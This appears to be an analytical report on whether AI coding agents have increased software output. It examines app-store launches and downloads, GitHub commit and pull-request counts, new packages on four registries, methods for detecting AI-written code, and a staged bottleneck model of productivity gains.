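Store rules also affect which software gets listed. Apple has blocked updates to some vibe-coding apps because it doesn't want people to make programs on an iPhone that bypass its review. A program that someone builds and runs inside such an app is new software with at least one user, but it isn't listed in the App Store. If Apple relaxed this rule, people might make more software but list less of it in the store.

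### Did people use the new apps?

The number of new apps on Apple's store doubled in the first half of 2026, but downloads rose by only 2 percent (Mendes 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Downloads had risen 3 percent in 2025. Worldwide phone app downloads were 37.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 0.1 percent from a year earlier.

These totals include apps that have been around for a decade, so they could hide a large rise in downloads of new apps if downloads of old ones fell. Demirer and colleagues measured new apps more directly. They grouped apps by the month they first appeared and added up each group's use over its first three months. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled.

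Total use of new apps did not rise with their number, so the average new app got less use. Total ratings on Apple's store and total downloads on Google Play were about the same for groups of apps released in 2025 as for those released in 2024. Downloads of new Chrome extensions fell quickly, as they had been doing before agents arrived.

A larger share of new apps also had almost no audience. The share of new iOS apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent. The increase was smaller on Google Play, where the cut-off was 100 downloads.

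Steam's figures point the same way, but less clearly. In the study of 53,597 games, about 28 percent had no player reviews. Among games with reviews, the median revenue was about $300, while the top 1 percent of games earned about 94 percent of all revenue. Alinea Analytics found that 83 percent of one month's launches on Steam never had more than ten people playing at once. A GamesRadar+ headline presented this as a finding about most games, but the 11,127 launches included demos and add-ons, so the share of full games that had more than ten players at once may be well above 17 percent.

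The app-store data end in May 2026, so the last apps with a full three months of use were released around February. The results therefore leave out the much larger groups of apps released that spring and summer. The researchers also note that users take time to discover new apps and that developers may need several versions to learn what users want.

### Weak apps or scarce attention

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat totals and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. One is that the extra apps aren't very good. AI makes it easier to produce a program that a store will accept, but testing, polishing and finding out what people want still take human effort. Easier publishing also brings in projects that nobody would previously have thought worth finishing.

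The other explanation is that people have only so much attention. Search results and recommendation pages don't get longer when more apps arrive. If twice as many apps compete for the same number of downloads, the average app gets half as many, even if all the apps are excellent.

Some evidence supports each explanation. Reports of clones, privacy problems and apps that don't work as advertised support the first. However, MacStories has received a flood of pitches from developers since late 2025 and has not noticed a meaningful drop in quality. But developers who write to a reviewer probably care about their apps more than most, and the article acknowledges that its author may not see the worst apps. The nearly flat worldwide downloads support the second explanation, because they leave new apps little room to grow except by taking downloads from others.

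One way to test the explanations is to look at developers who already had successful apps before 2025, since their skills have presumably not declined. If their newest apps are also attracting fewer early users than their older ones did, crowding is at least part of the problem. If only newcomers' apps are failing, weak apps are the better explanation. An app store could test this more directly by featuring a random selection of new apps and seeing whether people keep them.

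### Could people be finding better apps?

Flat use doesn't settle whether users have benefited. Someone who spends 20 minutes a day on a fitness app might switch to a new one that suits her better and still spend 20 minutes a day. Economists call this better matching. Demirer and colleagues argue that their data rule it out:

1. If the extra apps suited people better, enough users would switch to them to give each at least a modest audience.
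2. The share of new apps without even a modest audience has risen.
3. So the extra apps have not improved matching.

The share can rise while the number of apps with an audience also rises. Combining Sensor Tower's monthly averages for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 with the researchers' shares gives a rough idea of that number.

| | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New iOS apps a month | 42,700 | 78,600 |
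| Share with at least ten ratings | 21% | 14% |
| Number with at least ten ratings | 9,000 | 11,000 |

About 2,000 more apps a month were reaching a modest audience, even though each app was less likely to reach one. If the share of apps that do so drops from 21 to 14 percent, their number still rises as long as the total number of apps grows by more than 50 percent. The increase fits Goedecke's later finding that the number of modestly successful projects roughly doubled. Some of those 2,000 apps may well suit their users better than anything those users had before. The first premise is too strong because it requires nearly all the extra apps to succeed.

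Ten ratings is also a demanding test for a small app, since many people never rate anything. An app that manages bookings for a 40-member tennis club could meet the club's needs and still get only three ratings. This objection applies less to the Chrome results because they count downloads, and an extension that fewer than ten people have downloaded can't be helping many people.

Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers say only that their evidence does not strongly support better matching. This more cautious wording is the right one. Large gains in matching do look unlikely, because the store was adding about 36,000 more apps a month than a year earlier, while the number with at least ten ratings had grown by only about 6 percent as much. For a forecaster, the number of new apps that pass a small, fixed threshold of use would be more informative than either the raw count or the share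 that fails. Measuring matching itself would require following the same people over time to see whether they keep the new apps longer than the ones they replaced.

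## What do repositories, commits and packages show?

App stores record software when users can first get it, while GitHub records the work that comes before. Activity on GitHub has grown faster than the number of new apps. GitHub's annual Octoverse report counted 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Package registries fall in between, because a new package is software output but its users are mostly other programmers.

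### GitHub activity against its earlier trend

A push sends one or more commits from a developer's computer to GitHub. Malo and colleagues compared recent growth in pushes to public repositories with earlier growth, which had averaged 15 percent a year. In the first quarter of 2026, developers made 80 percent more pushes than a year before.

| Measure | Repositories covered | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
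| Pushes | Public | Up 15% a year on average | Up 80% in the first quarter of 2026 |
| New repositories | Public | | Up 67% on the previous twelve months |
| New accounts | | 5.9 million a quarter in 2023–24 | 13.7 million in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Merged pull requests | Public and private | 402 million in the year to September 2024 | 1.3 billion in the year to September 2026 |
| Commits | Public and private | 12.9 billion in the year to September 2025 | 34.3 billion in the year to September 2026 |

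After the 80 percent rise, pushes were 57 percent higher than another year of 15 percent growth would have made them, or about three years ahead of the trend. Pushes or other activity grew in 99 percent of the 184 economies in the data, so a local cause, such as one country's universities adopting GitHub, can't explain much of the rise.

Growth then sped up. *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026) compares September 2026 with September 2025 across public and private repositories. Monthly commits rose more than fivefold, to 7.38 billion, while pushes rose 4.9-fold and merged pull requests nearly fourfold.

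The yearly and monthly totals together roughly show when commits rose. If commits had grown at a steady rate from one September to the next, the total for those twelve months would have been about 47 billion. The actual total was 34.3 billion, so if GitHub counted commits the same way in both reports, much of the growth must have come late in that period. GitHub says that activity picked up around June. It mentions better models, better agent tools and more agents running on remote machines, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

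GitHub has changed what it counts, so its older figures may not be comparable with newer ones. In April 2026 its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that the site had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) took this as a 14-fold rise. Daigle's 2025 figure looks like the 986 million in GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, which uses the number once for pushes and once for commits. The 2026 Octoverse report counts 12.9 billion commits in the year to September 2025, so most of the 14-fold rise probably comes from comparing two different counts. GitHub has since recalculated pushes for 2024 and 2025 using matching definitions, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) explains.

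### More people or busier people?

Newcomers can raise the number of pushes without making anyone more productive, just as they can with new apps. They can also lower the average per account. Suppose 100 established developers each push code ten times a week, and 50 newcomers join who each push four times a week. Total pushes rise 20 percent, from 1,000 to 1,200, and pushes per account fall from ten to eight, although the established developers push as often as before.

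GitHub added accounts more than twice as fast in early 2026 as in 2023 and 2024, so this problem is real. At 13.7 million a quarter, GitHub would add about 55 million accounts in a year, or roughly 30 percent of the 180 million it already had. Pushes rose much more, by 80 percent. But many old accounts are inactive, so newcomers could make up a much larger share of the people pushing code.

Some growth in accounts also has nothing to do with better tools. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* describes rapid growth in Syria from late 2025, when the company broadened access there after governments relaxed sanctions. Syria is too small to affect the world total much, but a forecaster looking only at its chart might wrongly attribute the growth to coding agents.

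To separate newcomers from busier professionals, researchers have to follow the same developers over time, as Demirer and colleagues did.

### How researchers recognise AI-written code

Coding agents often leave traces in a repository, but autocomplete doesn't, because the developer commits the suggested code as her own. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for these traces in *Agentic Much?*, using a list that covers more than 50 agents.

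| Method | What researchers look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credit lines | A line in the commit message, such as "Co-authored-by", that names an AI tool | Users can switch it off |
| Agent accounts | A commit or pull request with an agent as its recorded author | Misses agents that work under a developer's name |
| Configuration files | Files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which tell agents how to work on the project | Show that someone set up an agent, but not what it wrote |
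| Trained classifiers | Code that resembles known AI output | Can mislabel code either way, and AI's style changes with each model |

Searching by one method alone can miss many projects that use coding agents. At the end of October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 7.89 percent of 129,134 projects. They also report traces in commits at 8.64 percent and an overall estimate of 15.85 percent. The overall estimate matches the other two figures exactly if the 8.64 percent is a share of the projects without agent files, in which case a search for files alone would have missed half of the projects using agents. Their high estimate is 22.6 percent.

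A package can also be matched to the wrong repository. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), a check of widely used packages, includes a nine-year-old JavaScript utility called base. Its listed GitHub address now leads to an unrelated blockchain project, because GitHub let someone else take the old name. Following the link would have credited base with that project's 3,135 commits and 273 signs of AI use. Checking the repository's permanent ID number caught the error.

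Classifiers don't need a trace, so they can also detect code from autocomplete and chatbots. Researchers train them on examples of human and AI code to estimate which kind a new piece of code most resembles. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Daniotti and colleagues used this method to estimate that AI wrote about 29 percent of new Python functions by American developers at the end of 2024. This is a useful record of how far AI coding had spread before agents, but it doesn't cover 2026.

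### The 16.46 million credited commits

Malo and colleagues searched public commits for lines crediting an AI agent and for agents listed as authors. They counted 16.46 million such commits in September 2026, 19.8 times the count a year earlier, which was therefore about 830,000. Claude Code accounted for 87 percent of the September 2026 count.

The count could be too low because developers can remove the credit line, some agents never add one, and GitHub's search sometimes returns incomplete results. It could be too high because a commit that names two tools may appear in the results for both, and because copies of a repository repeat its commits. A credit line also doesn't show how much the AI wrote, since an agent that fixes one typo may get the same line as an agent that wrote the whole program.

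Two estimates of weekly Claude Code commits differ by about a fifth. Malo and colleagues' figures imply about 3.3 million in September, while *The AI coding tool index* (2026) estimated 4.1 million at the start of August. Use of Claude Code probably didn't fall that much in between, so the gap more likely comes from how the two searches worked. Both show growth of roughly twentyfold or more in a year, which an error of a fifth hardly affects. However, if more developers left the credit line switched on in 2026, AI use would have grown less than the credits did.

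Credited commits explain surprisingly little of the growth in public commits. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) gives weekly totals for the same site:

| Week beginning | Public commits | Credited to Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | 27.7 million | 180,000 | 0.7% |
| 16 March 2026 | 57.8 million | 2.6 million | 4.5% |

Public commits rose by 30.1 million a week. Commits credited to Claude Code made up 2.4 million of that rise, or 8 percent. All AI tools together were credited on about 5 percent of commits by March, so credited commits can't account for more than a tenth of the rise. Either many commits made with AI carried no credit line, or most of the growth came from something else, such as new developers or scripts that commit automatically.

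Figures for pull requests suggest that uncredited AI is at least part of the answer. GitHub detected that an agent had written the first draft of 17 percent of all pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent in September. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures include private repositories, where habits may differ, and GitHub treats them as minimums. They imply that pull requests without a detected agent also rose, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. It is hard to see why people working without agents would have produced so many more in six months, unless there were many more of these people.

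Credit counts are even less suited to ranking the tools. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million public commits and pull requests to agents, 83 percent of them to Claude Code. But it counts pull requests for Codex and commits for Replit, whose agent makes a commit at every prompt. If a Codex user and a Replit user each make the same small game in 20 prompts, Codex may get one credit and Replit 20.

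The count of 16.46 million commits crediting AI covers only public repositories, while GitHub's total of 7.38 billion commits for the same month covers public and private ones. Dividing the first by the second, which gives about 0.2 percent, would therefore also be a mistake.

### New packages on four registries

Publishing a package takes more deliberate effort than making a commit, but its author may abandon it the next day. Malo and colleagues tried to exclude such packages from their counts. They counted a new Python project on PyPI only if it had a second release within 90 days, and a Rust package on crates.io only if it had more than one version by the time they collected the data. On RubyGems, the Ruby registry, they counted any package that was still listed. For Packagist, the PHP registry, they had only the net number of packages added each month.

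These rules can also distort the trend. A crates.io package from 2019 has had seven years to reach a second version, while one from spring 2026 has had a few months. The rule therefore tends to understate recent growth, which makes the rise on crates.io more convincing. The RubyGems count may instead overstate recent growth, because the registry may not yet have found and removed the latest spam.

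The screening reduces the apparent fall in new RubyGems packages in February 2025 from more than half to about an eighth. Packages that the registry later removed, many of them probably spam, must have inflated the unscreened count before then.

#### Separating the jump from the slope

The model from the smoking-ban study allowed one break in the trend. Malo and colleagues used two, one in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and one in February 2025, when Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code:

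log yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Gₜ + β₃(t − t₁)Gₜ + β₄Aₜ + β₅(t − t₂)Aₜ + month effects + error

Here yₜ is the number of new packages in a month, and t₁ and t₂ are the two break dates. Gₜ changes from 0 to 1 at the first break, and Aₜ at the second. β₄ is the jump in February 2025, and β₅ is the change in slope from then on. The month effects allow for regular seasonal patterns, such as a quiet December. The researchers also widened their margins of error because unusually busy months tend to follow one another.

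The results are in log points, which can be added together. Two rises of 10 log points make a rise of exactly 20, whereas two rises of 10 percent make a rise of 21 percent. The two units differ greatly for large changes; for example, a rise of 120 log points means that a number has more than tripled.

The last column below compares the count in February 2026 with the count projected from the 2023 and 2024 trend, so it includes both the jump and a year of the new slope.

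| Registry | Jump in February 2025 (log points) | Change in slope (log points a year) | Count after a year, against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | +10 | +18 | 1.3 times |
| crates.io | −27 | +120 | 2.5 times |
| RubyGems | −13 | +85 | 2.0 times |
| Packagist | −9 | +55 | 1.6 times |

On three of the registries, the count started below its old trend but rose more steeply and passed it within about three months. Only PyPI's count jumped upwards, by about 11 percent, and its slope changed the least.

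The number of new packages on PyPI grew by 26 percent a year before ChatGPT, 1 percent a year between ChatGPT and the first agents, and 23 percent a year afterwards. Growth under agents was therefore faster than in the period just before them, but no faster than before ChatGPT. On crates.io, the rates for the same three periods were 39, 19 and 123 percent, so recent growth there is far above both earlier rates.

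Better tools should not have reduced the number of packages, so the slump after ChatGPT's release needs a separate explanation. Malo and colleagues mention hiring, interest rates and changes in how the United States taxed software development as other influences on their series. If a weak job market held back Python packages in 2023 and 2024, some of the later recovery may be unrelated to agents.

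#### Moving the break

The test that moved the crates.io break between August 2024 and August 2025 covered the other registries too. The ChatGPT break stayed fixed throughout.

| Registry | Range of slope changes (log points a year) | Date that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | +13 to +26 | August 2024 |
| crates.io | +82 to +178 | August 2025 |
| RubyGems | +66 to +92 | May 2025 |
| Packagist | +45 to +73 | August 2025 |

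Growth sped up on every registry whichever month is taken as the start, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the choice of February. Its date is much less clear, because three of the four best-fitting months are the first or last one tested, and a month outside that range might fit better. For PyPI, the best-fitting month is half a year before agents were in wide use.

Dates a year apart fit gradual adoption better than a single event that affected all programmers at once, which should have produced similar dates on all four registries. Programmers in different languages may have taken up agents at different times, though causes particular to each registry could also explain the gap. The crates.io result is the hardest to explain without agents, because the change is so large and came after the agents arrived.

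Downloads also grew faster after February 2025. Annual growth rose by 25 log points on PyPI and by 60 on npm, the JavaScript registry, while the change on Packagist was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence that more people were using packages, because automated tests often download a project's packages each time they run, and GitHub's testing service ran four times as many jobs in September 2026 as a year before.

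### Did popular packages change more often?

Alexis Gallagher and Rens Dimmendaal of the AI laboratory Answer.AI thought the number of new packages was a poor test, since anyone can upload a trivial one. In *So where are all the AI apps?* (March 2026), they also looked at the 15,000 Python packages most downloaded in December 2025. They grouped these by the year each first appeared and calculated the median number of releases in each year of a package's life.

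Packages from 2014 had a median of six releases in their first year, compared with ten for those from 2019 and 13 for those from after ChatGPT's release. The rise began too early for AI to be the cause, and Gallagher and Dimmendaal suggest that automatic tools for testing and publishing may explain it. Packages still received fewer updates as they got older.

The exception was software about AI. Among the more popular half of the sample, AI packages that appeared after ChatGPT came out had 21 to 26 releases in their first year, while other packages stayed at about ten. People who build AI tools may be better at using them, but they may also have more money and staff, because investors were funding AI software of every kind. The increase was larger among popular AI packages, which suggests that money is at least part of the explanation, since skill alone should have helped the less popular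 ones too.

The study was done too early to provide much evidence about agents. A package from June 2024 finished its first year in June 2025, only a few months after agents became common. Older packages had the rest of 2025 to show an effect, but that was still early in the spread of agents. The sample also includes only packages that were popular in December 2025, so it leaves out any that had lost popularity by then.

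In April, Gallagher and Dimmendaal added a note saying that PyPI had received more than 25,000 new packages in March 2026, nearly twice as many as in March 2025. One month is weak evidence, especially since malware and spam caused earlier spikes on PyPI. Still, anyone who had taken their original chart as proof that agents weren't adding packages would have had reason to reconsider within weeks of its publication.

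Counts of new packages and counts of updates can both be accurate and still show different trends. Suppose 5,000 people who have never published anything each use an agent to make and publish a small Python tool. The number of new packages rises by 5,000, but popular packages are unaffected. Suppose instead that the maintainers of a popular charting package use agents to fix 300 old bugs. Their users benefit a great deal, but the registry gains no new package. It may not gain an extra release either, if the maintainers publish on a fixed monthly schedule and put more fixes into each version.

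New packages are therefore better evidence of how many people are starting and publishing projects, while updates to popular packages are better evidence of whether the software people already rely on is changing faster. The median number of releases per package is also slow to change. It would stay the same if AI doubled releases only among the busiest quarter of packages. The share of packages that at least doubled their releases from the previous year would be a better early sign.

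### Projects on Hacker News

Show HN posts are a further check, because people write them about projects they think are worth showing to strangers. Malo and colleagues counted an average of 3,846 posts a month over the latest year, against 823 in early 2022. Show HN's share of all Hacker News stories rose from 3.3 to 12.9 percent. Those figures imply that total stories grew by only about 20 percent, so a busier forum can't explain the increase.

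However, the comparison starts in 2022, so it doesn't by itself show that the change began when agents arrived. Pete Goldsmith's count, which covers the year to February 2026, is better evidence of timing. Posting is also free, and some of the programs may stop working a month later.

### Smaller commits, abandoned projects and private work

Human developers usually committed when they finished a piece of work, but agents often commit "after nearly every action", according to the GitHub engineer Brian Celenza. If an agent makes ten commits for work that a person would have recorded in two, the commit count rises fivefold even though the amount of work is the same.

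This habit probably explains only part of the fivefold rise in commits. Merged pull requests rose nearly fourfold over the same year, so commits per merged pull request rose by only about a quarter. Agents' pull requests are more likely than others to change several files (87 percent do, compared with 79 percent), which suggests that pull requests haven't become smaller. A change in how developers work alone could matter more. They used to send changes straight to the main version, but some agents open a pull request for every task, so one person can merge dozens of pull requests a week without anyone else reading them.

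GitHub says the volume of contributions has strained some volunteer communities, and it now lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders or refuse them altogether. If many projects use these limits, the number of opened pull requests could fall even while agents produce as much code as ever.

The number of new repositories is the easiest of GitHub's counts to inflate, because creating one takes seconds and most people never delete the ones they abandon. The 67 percent rise is also somewhat too large because GitHub's search, like today's app-store catalogues, omits deleted entries, and older repositories have had more time to be deleted. Counting only repositories that still receive commits six months after their creation would exclude many experiments, but it would delay the figures by six months, and agents could still keep a project looking busy. Among repositories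 created in the latest Octoverse year, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without. The files may not be the cause, since people may add them mainly to projects they already take seriously.

Most of GitHub's activity is private. The 27.7 million public commits in the last week of September 2025 equate to about 120 million a month, while GitHub counted about 1.4 billion commits in total that September. If the two counts are comparable, more than nine in ten commits were private. Projects can also move between private and public, so a hobbyist who makes a private project public adds to the public counts without writing any new code.

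## Why does much more code lead to only a few more releases?

Newcomers and busier professionals both add to GitHub's totals, so the totals can't show how much AI tools changed what one developer produces. Demirer and colleagues measured that change by following more than 100,000 developers before and after they started using a tool. They added up the separate effects of autocomplete, supervised agents and unattended agents, and estimated that the tools raised commits by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent.

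### Comparing adopters with developers a year earlier

The researchers first had to determine when each developer adopted each tool. For Copilot, they used Microsoft's records. For Claude Code, they used the developer's first commit to a CLAUDE.md file, and for unattended agents, the first pull request that an agent opened on the developer's behalf.

They then paired each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools. The partner had opened a pull request a year before the adopter started, and had made a similar number of commits over the preceding eleven weeks. Someone who took up Claude Code on 10 June 2025 might be paired with someone who was active on 10 June 2024. The researchers went back a year because many developers in 2025 were using AI without leaving a public trace, and comparing adopters with them would have made the tools look less useful than they were.

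Each developer's output is measured against her own earlier average. If an adopter goes from four commits a week to ten, her output rises 150 percent. If her partner goes from five to six, a rise of 20 percent, the estimated effect is the difference, 130 percent. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption because people experiment heavily with a new tool at first.

Going back a year has a cost. Anything else that changed between 2024 and 2025 counts as part of the tool's effect.

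### The gains at each stage

The table gives the percentage rise at each stage. For developers who had also adopted an unattended agent, the researchers separated the work in the agent's pull requests (last row) from the developers' other work.

| Tool | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Repositories | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 51 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
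| Supervised agents, combined | 741 | 187 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| – Claude Code | 981 | 288 | 199 | 146 | 49 | 29 |
| – Copilot's agent mode | 471 | 106 | 43 | 21 | 11 | 1 |
| – Codex adopters' other work | 793 | 186 | 94 | 62 | 15 | 0 |
| – GitHub agent adopters' other work | 640 | 158 | 83 | 67 | 28 | 38 |
| Unattended agents' pull requests | 658 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 14 | |

This shrinking of the gain from one stage to the next is called attenuation. It appears with every tool, though the gain doesn't always shrink at every stage. Unattended agents increased pull requests more than commits, probably because they submit their work by opening pull requests.

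The 20 percent rise in releases is an average of results that differed widely by tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's unattended agent had about 30 to 40 percent more releases, while those who adopted Codex had almost no increase, despite making nearly twice as many commits of their own. The study can't separate the effect of the tools from differences between the people who chose them.

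The researchers' count of releases can also rise without any project releasing more often. For each week, they took the projects a developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks and counted how many published at least one release, whether the developer or a colleague published it. A developer who contributes to more projects will therefore have a higher count. Supervised agents raised the number of repositories developers worked on each week by 26 percent, which would be enough to explain the whole rise in releases.

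The count also leaves out developers who released nothing in the eleven weeks before adoption, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. Only about 12 percent of the agent adoptions in the study remain. A student who uses an agent to publish her first program, for example, is not in the data. People like her may have contributed a good deal to the growth in new apps, so the 20 percent figure is a poor guide to how fast the total number of releases should grow.

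### Were the adopters already getting busier?

Developers often try a new tool when they are starting a project, and they would have written more code then anyway. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two products that don't use AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers could detect Docker's adoption in the same way as Claude Code's, from a file that developers add to a project.

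| Tool | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Repositories | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Pro | 179 | 26 | 14 | −23 | 4 | 8 |
| Docker | 183 | 68 | 23 | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| Autocomplete | 228 | 51 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Supervised agents | 741 | 187 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |

The GitHub Pro figures come from about 1,200 people at most and are too imprecise to be much help. The Docker figures are more useful. Docker adopters also became more active, but most of the increase faded within about five weeks, while the effect of supervised agents on commits was still present after thirty. Even if Docker did nothing for productivity and its entire 23 percent increase came from people adopting it at busy times, subtracting it would leave agents with an 86 percent gain in commits, so self-selection can't explain most of the agents' effect.

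The rise in releases is much less certain. Subtracting the 12 percent rise after adopting Docker from the 20 percent rise after adopting agents leaves 8 points, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true figure could be zero. This probably understates the agents' effect, because Docker may itself help people release software, and some of those who adopted it in 2025 were probably also using coding agents. A fair reading is that supervised agents raised these developers' releases by between zero and 25 percent.

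Docker's figures also look a lot like autocomplete's. This pattern, a large rise in lines of code but only a small rise in releases, is evidently not unique to AI and may occur whenever developers start something new. The autocomplete figures have better outside support, since earlier field experiments found that autocomplete raised productivity by about 26 percent, not far from the 36 percent rise in commits here.

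### Small developers count as much as large ones

All these percentages are averages of each developer's change. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 percent. Their combined output rises from 101 commits to 112, or 11 percent. A forecaster predicting total output needs the combined figure.

The difference is large in practice. The researchers split developers into ten equal groups by their earlier output, separately for each measure, and estimated the effect of supervised agents in each group.

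| Measure | Least active tenth | Fifth group | Most active tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | up 13,109% | up 220% | down 3% |
| Commits | up 1,285% | up 91% | up 12% |
| Pull requests | up 262% | up 86% | up 9% |
| Releases | up 59% | up 35% | down 1% |

The people who already published most had no measurable gain in releases. Because they contribute most to the total, the number of releases from established developers may have risen by much less than 20 percent. The estimates for this group could be somewhat low, because the study caps extreme changes and the most active people tend to have the largest absolute changes. But capping is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the gains shrink steadily from the least active group to the most active.

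### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain attenuation with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and work done at the stage itself. For instance, someone has to check that code does what it should before it becomes a commit. If AI produces more code but nobody has more time to check it, commits rise by less than code does. The increase shrinks again at each later stage.

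If output at one stage is multiplied by G, output at the next is multiplied by

[θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Two numbers determine how much of the gain passes from one stage to the next. The first, θ, measures how much a stage's output depends on the previous stage's output. When θ is 0.75, a 1 percent rise in the previous stage's output raises this stage's output by about 0.75 percent. The second, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more output from the previous stage can make up for a shortage of work at this one. If σ were zero, the two would be needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames alone would be useless. If σ were 1 or more, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of checking.

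The researchers chose the values that best fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. That makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete raised lines by 228 percent, so G starts at 3.28. For files:

1. 3.28 to the power −3 is 0.028.
2. 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 is 0.271.
3. 0.271 to the power −1/3 is 1.54.

The model therefore predicts 54 percent more files. Using 1.54 as the new G gives the prediction for commits, and repeating this step gives the predictions for the later stages.

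| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Unlimited code, predicted | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 228% | (starting value) | unlimited | 741% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% | 65% |
| Repositories | 14% | 13% | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% | 20% |

The fourth column shows what would happen if AI could write any amount of code instantly but did nothing else. As G grows without limit, G⁻³ shrinks to zero, so files can rise by at most 59 percent. The resulting gain in releases is only about 9 percent, and autocomplete had already achieved almost all of that.

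If the model is right, making AI faster at writing code will hardly affect releases, and forecasters should watch for tools that help at later stages. In the model, directly doubling pull requests would raise releases by 25 percent, nearly three times as much as unlimited code would. Even unlimited pull requests would raise releases by only 32 percent. For releases to double, AI would have to take over much of the work of combining changes into a finished project and publishing it.

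The effects of supervised agents already exceed the ceiling at every stage. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with work other than writing code, such as summarising changes and preparing pull requests. Once Docker's effect is subtracted, the evidence for this is still good for commits and pull requests but weak for releases, where the remaining 8 percent is below the ceiling.

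The calculation also assumes that people do no more work at the later stages than before. Suppose writing code used to take a third of a developer's time, and she now spends that time on the later stages instead. Her work there rises by half, which raises the maximum increase in releases from 9 percent to 64 percent. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that Demirer recommends a similar change to companies, with smaller teams and more people assigned to merging, releasing and maintaining software. Releases could therefore pick up without better AI if organisations reassigned their staff.

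### How firm is the 9 percent ceiling?

The researchers call their model highly stylised and its results suggestive. They fitted two numbers to five measurements and assumed both are the same at every stage, although checking a commit and publishing a release are very different jobs. The model overpredicts the rise in pull requests, and it can't reproduce autocomplete's slightly larger effect on repositories than on pull requests.

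The more serious problem is that the estimate of σ may be too low because AI tends to write wordy code. The low estimate comes largely from the steep drop between lines and files. If an agent uses 30 lines where a person would have used ten, the line count triples but the program does no more than before, so some of that drop would come from padding.

Leaving out lines and starting from files shows how much this matters. With σ = 1, the formula reduces to G^θ, which has no ceiling. If θ is 0.7, this version fits the autocomplete results nearly as well as the original does, and it fits the results for supervised agents much better.

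| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted without lines | Supervised agents, measured | Supervised agents, predicted without lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | (starting value) | 187% | (starting value) |
| Commits | 36% | 33% | 109% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 22% | 65% | 68% |
| Repositories | 14% | 15% | 26% | 44% |
| Releases | 10% | 10% | 20% | 29% |

This version closely predicts the agents' commits and pull requests without assuming that agents help at those stages. It overpredicts repositories and releases, so something in the final stages seems to limit agents more than it limited autocomplete. The gap between the agents' results and the original ceiling is therefore weak evidence about where agents help.

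Forecasters should not rely on the 9 percent figure, but even without a ceiling, developers would have to change about 18 times as many files to double their releases. Help with the later stages would still be a far easier way to double them.

Wordier code doesn't affect counts of commits, pull requests or releases, and the gains shrink across those too. But agents could also inflate the number of commits by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Demirer and colleagues reply that the average commit did not contain fewer lines after adoption. This only partly answers the concern, because wordier code could keep the line count up even if each commit contained less work. They also argue that smaller commits would make the gains seem to shrink less than they do. That is true between lines and commits, but between commits and releases the gains would seem to shrink more. The fall in the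 gain from 65 percent for pull requests to 20 percent for releases is somewhat more reliable evidence, although agents have changed how people use pull requests as well.

Some of the extra code could also be going into larger releases, since teams that publish on a fixed schedule may put more into each version.

### Looking for the bottleneck inside companies

The study covers only public repositories. Using GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the researchers found that their method identified 24 percent of the people using GitHub's unattended agent. The rest used it only in private repositories. Among the people identified, 73 percent of their use was public, so the study describes these developers well but may not describe people who work entirely on company code.

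*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 companies on Jellyfish, a service for tracking the work of engineering teams, to compare companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. These gains are much smaller than those on public GitHub, partly because a company counts as an adopter even if many of its developers never use the agent.

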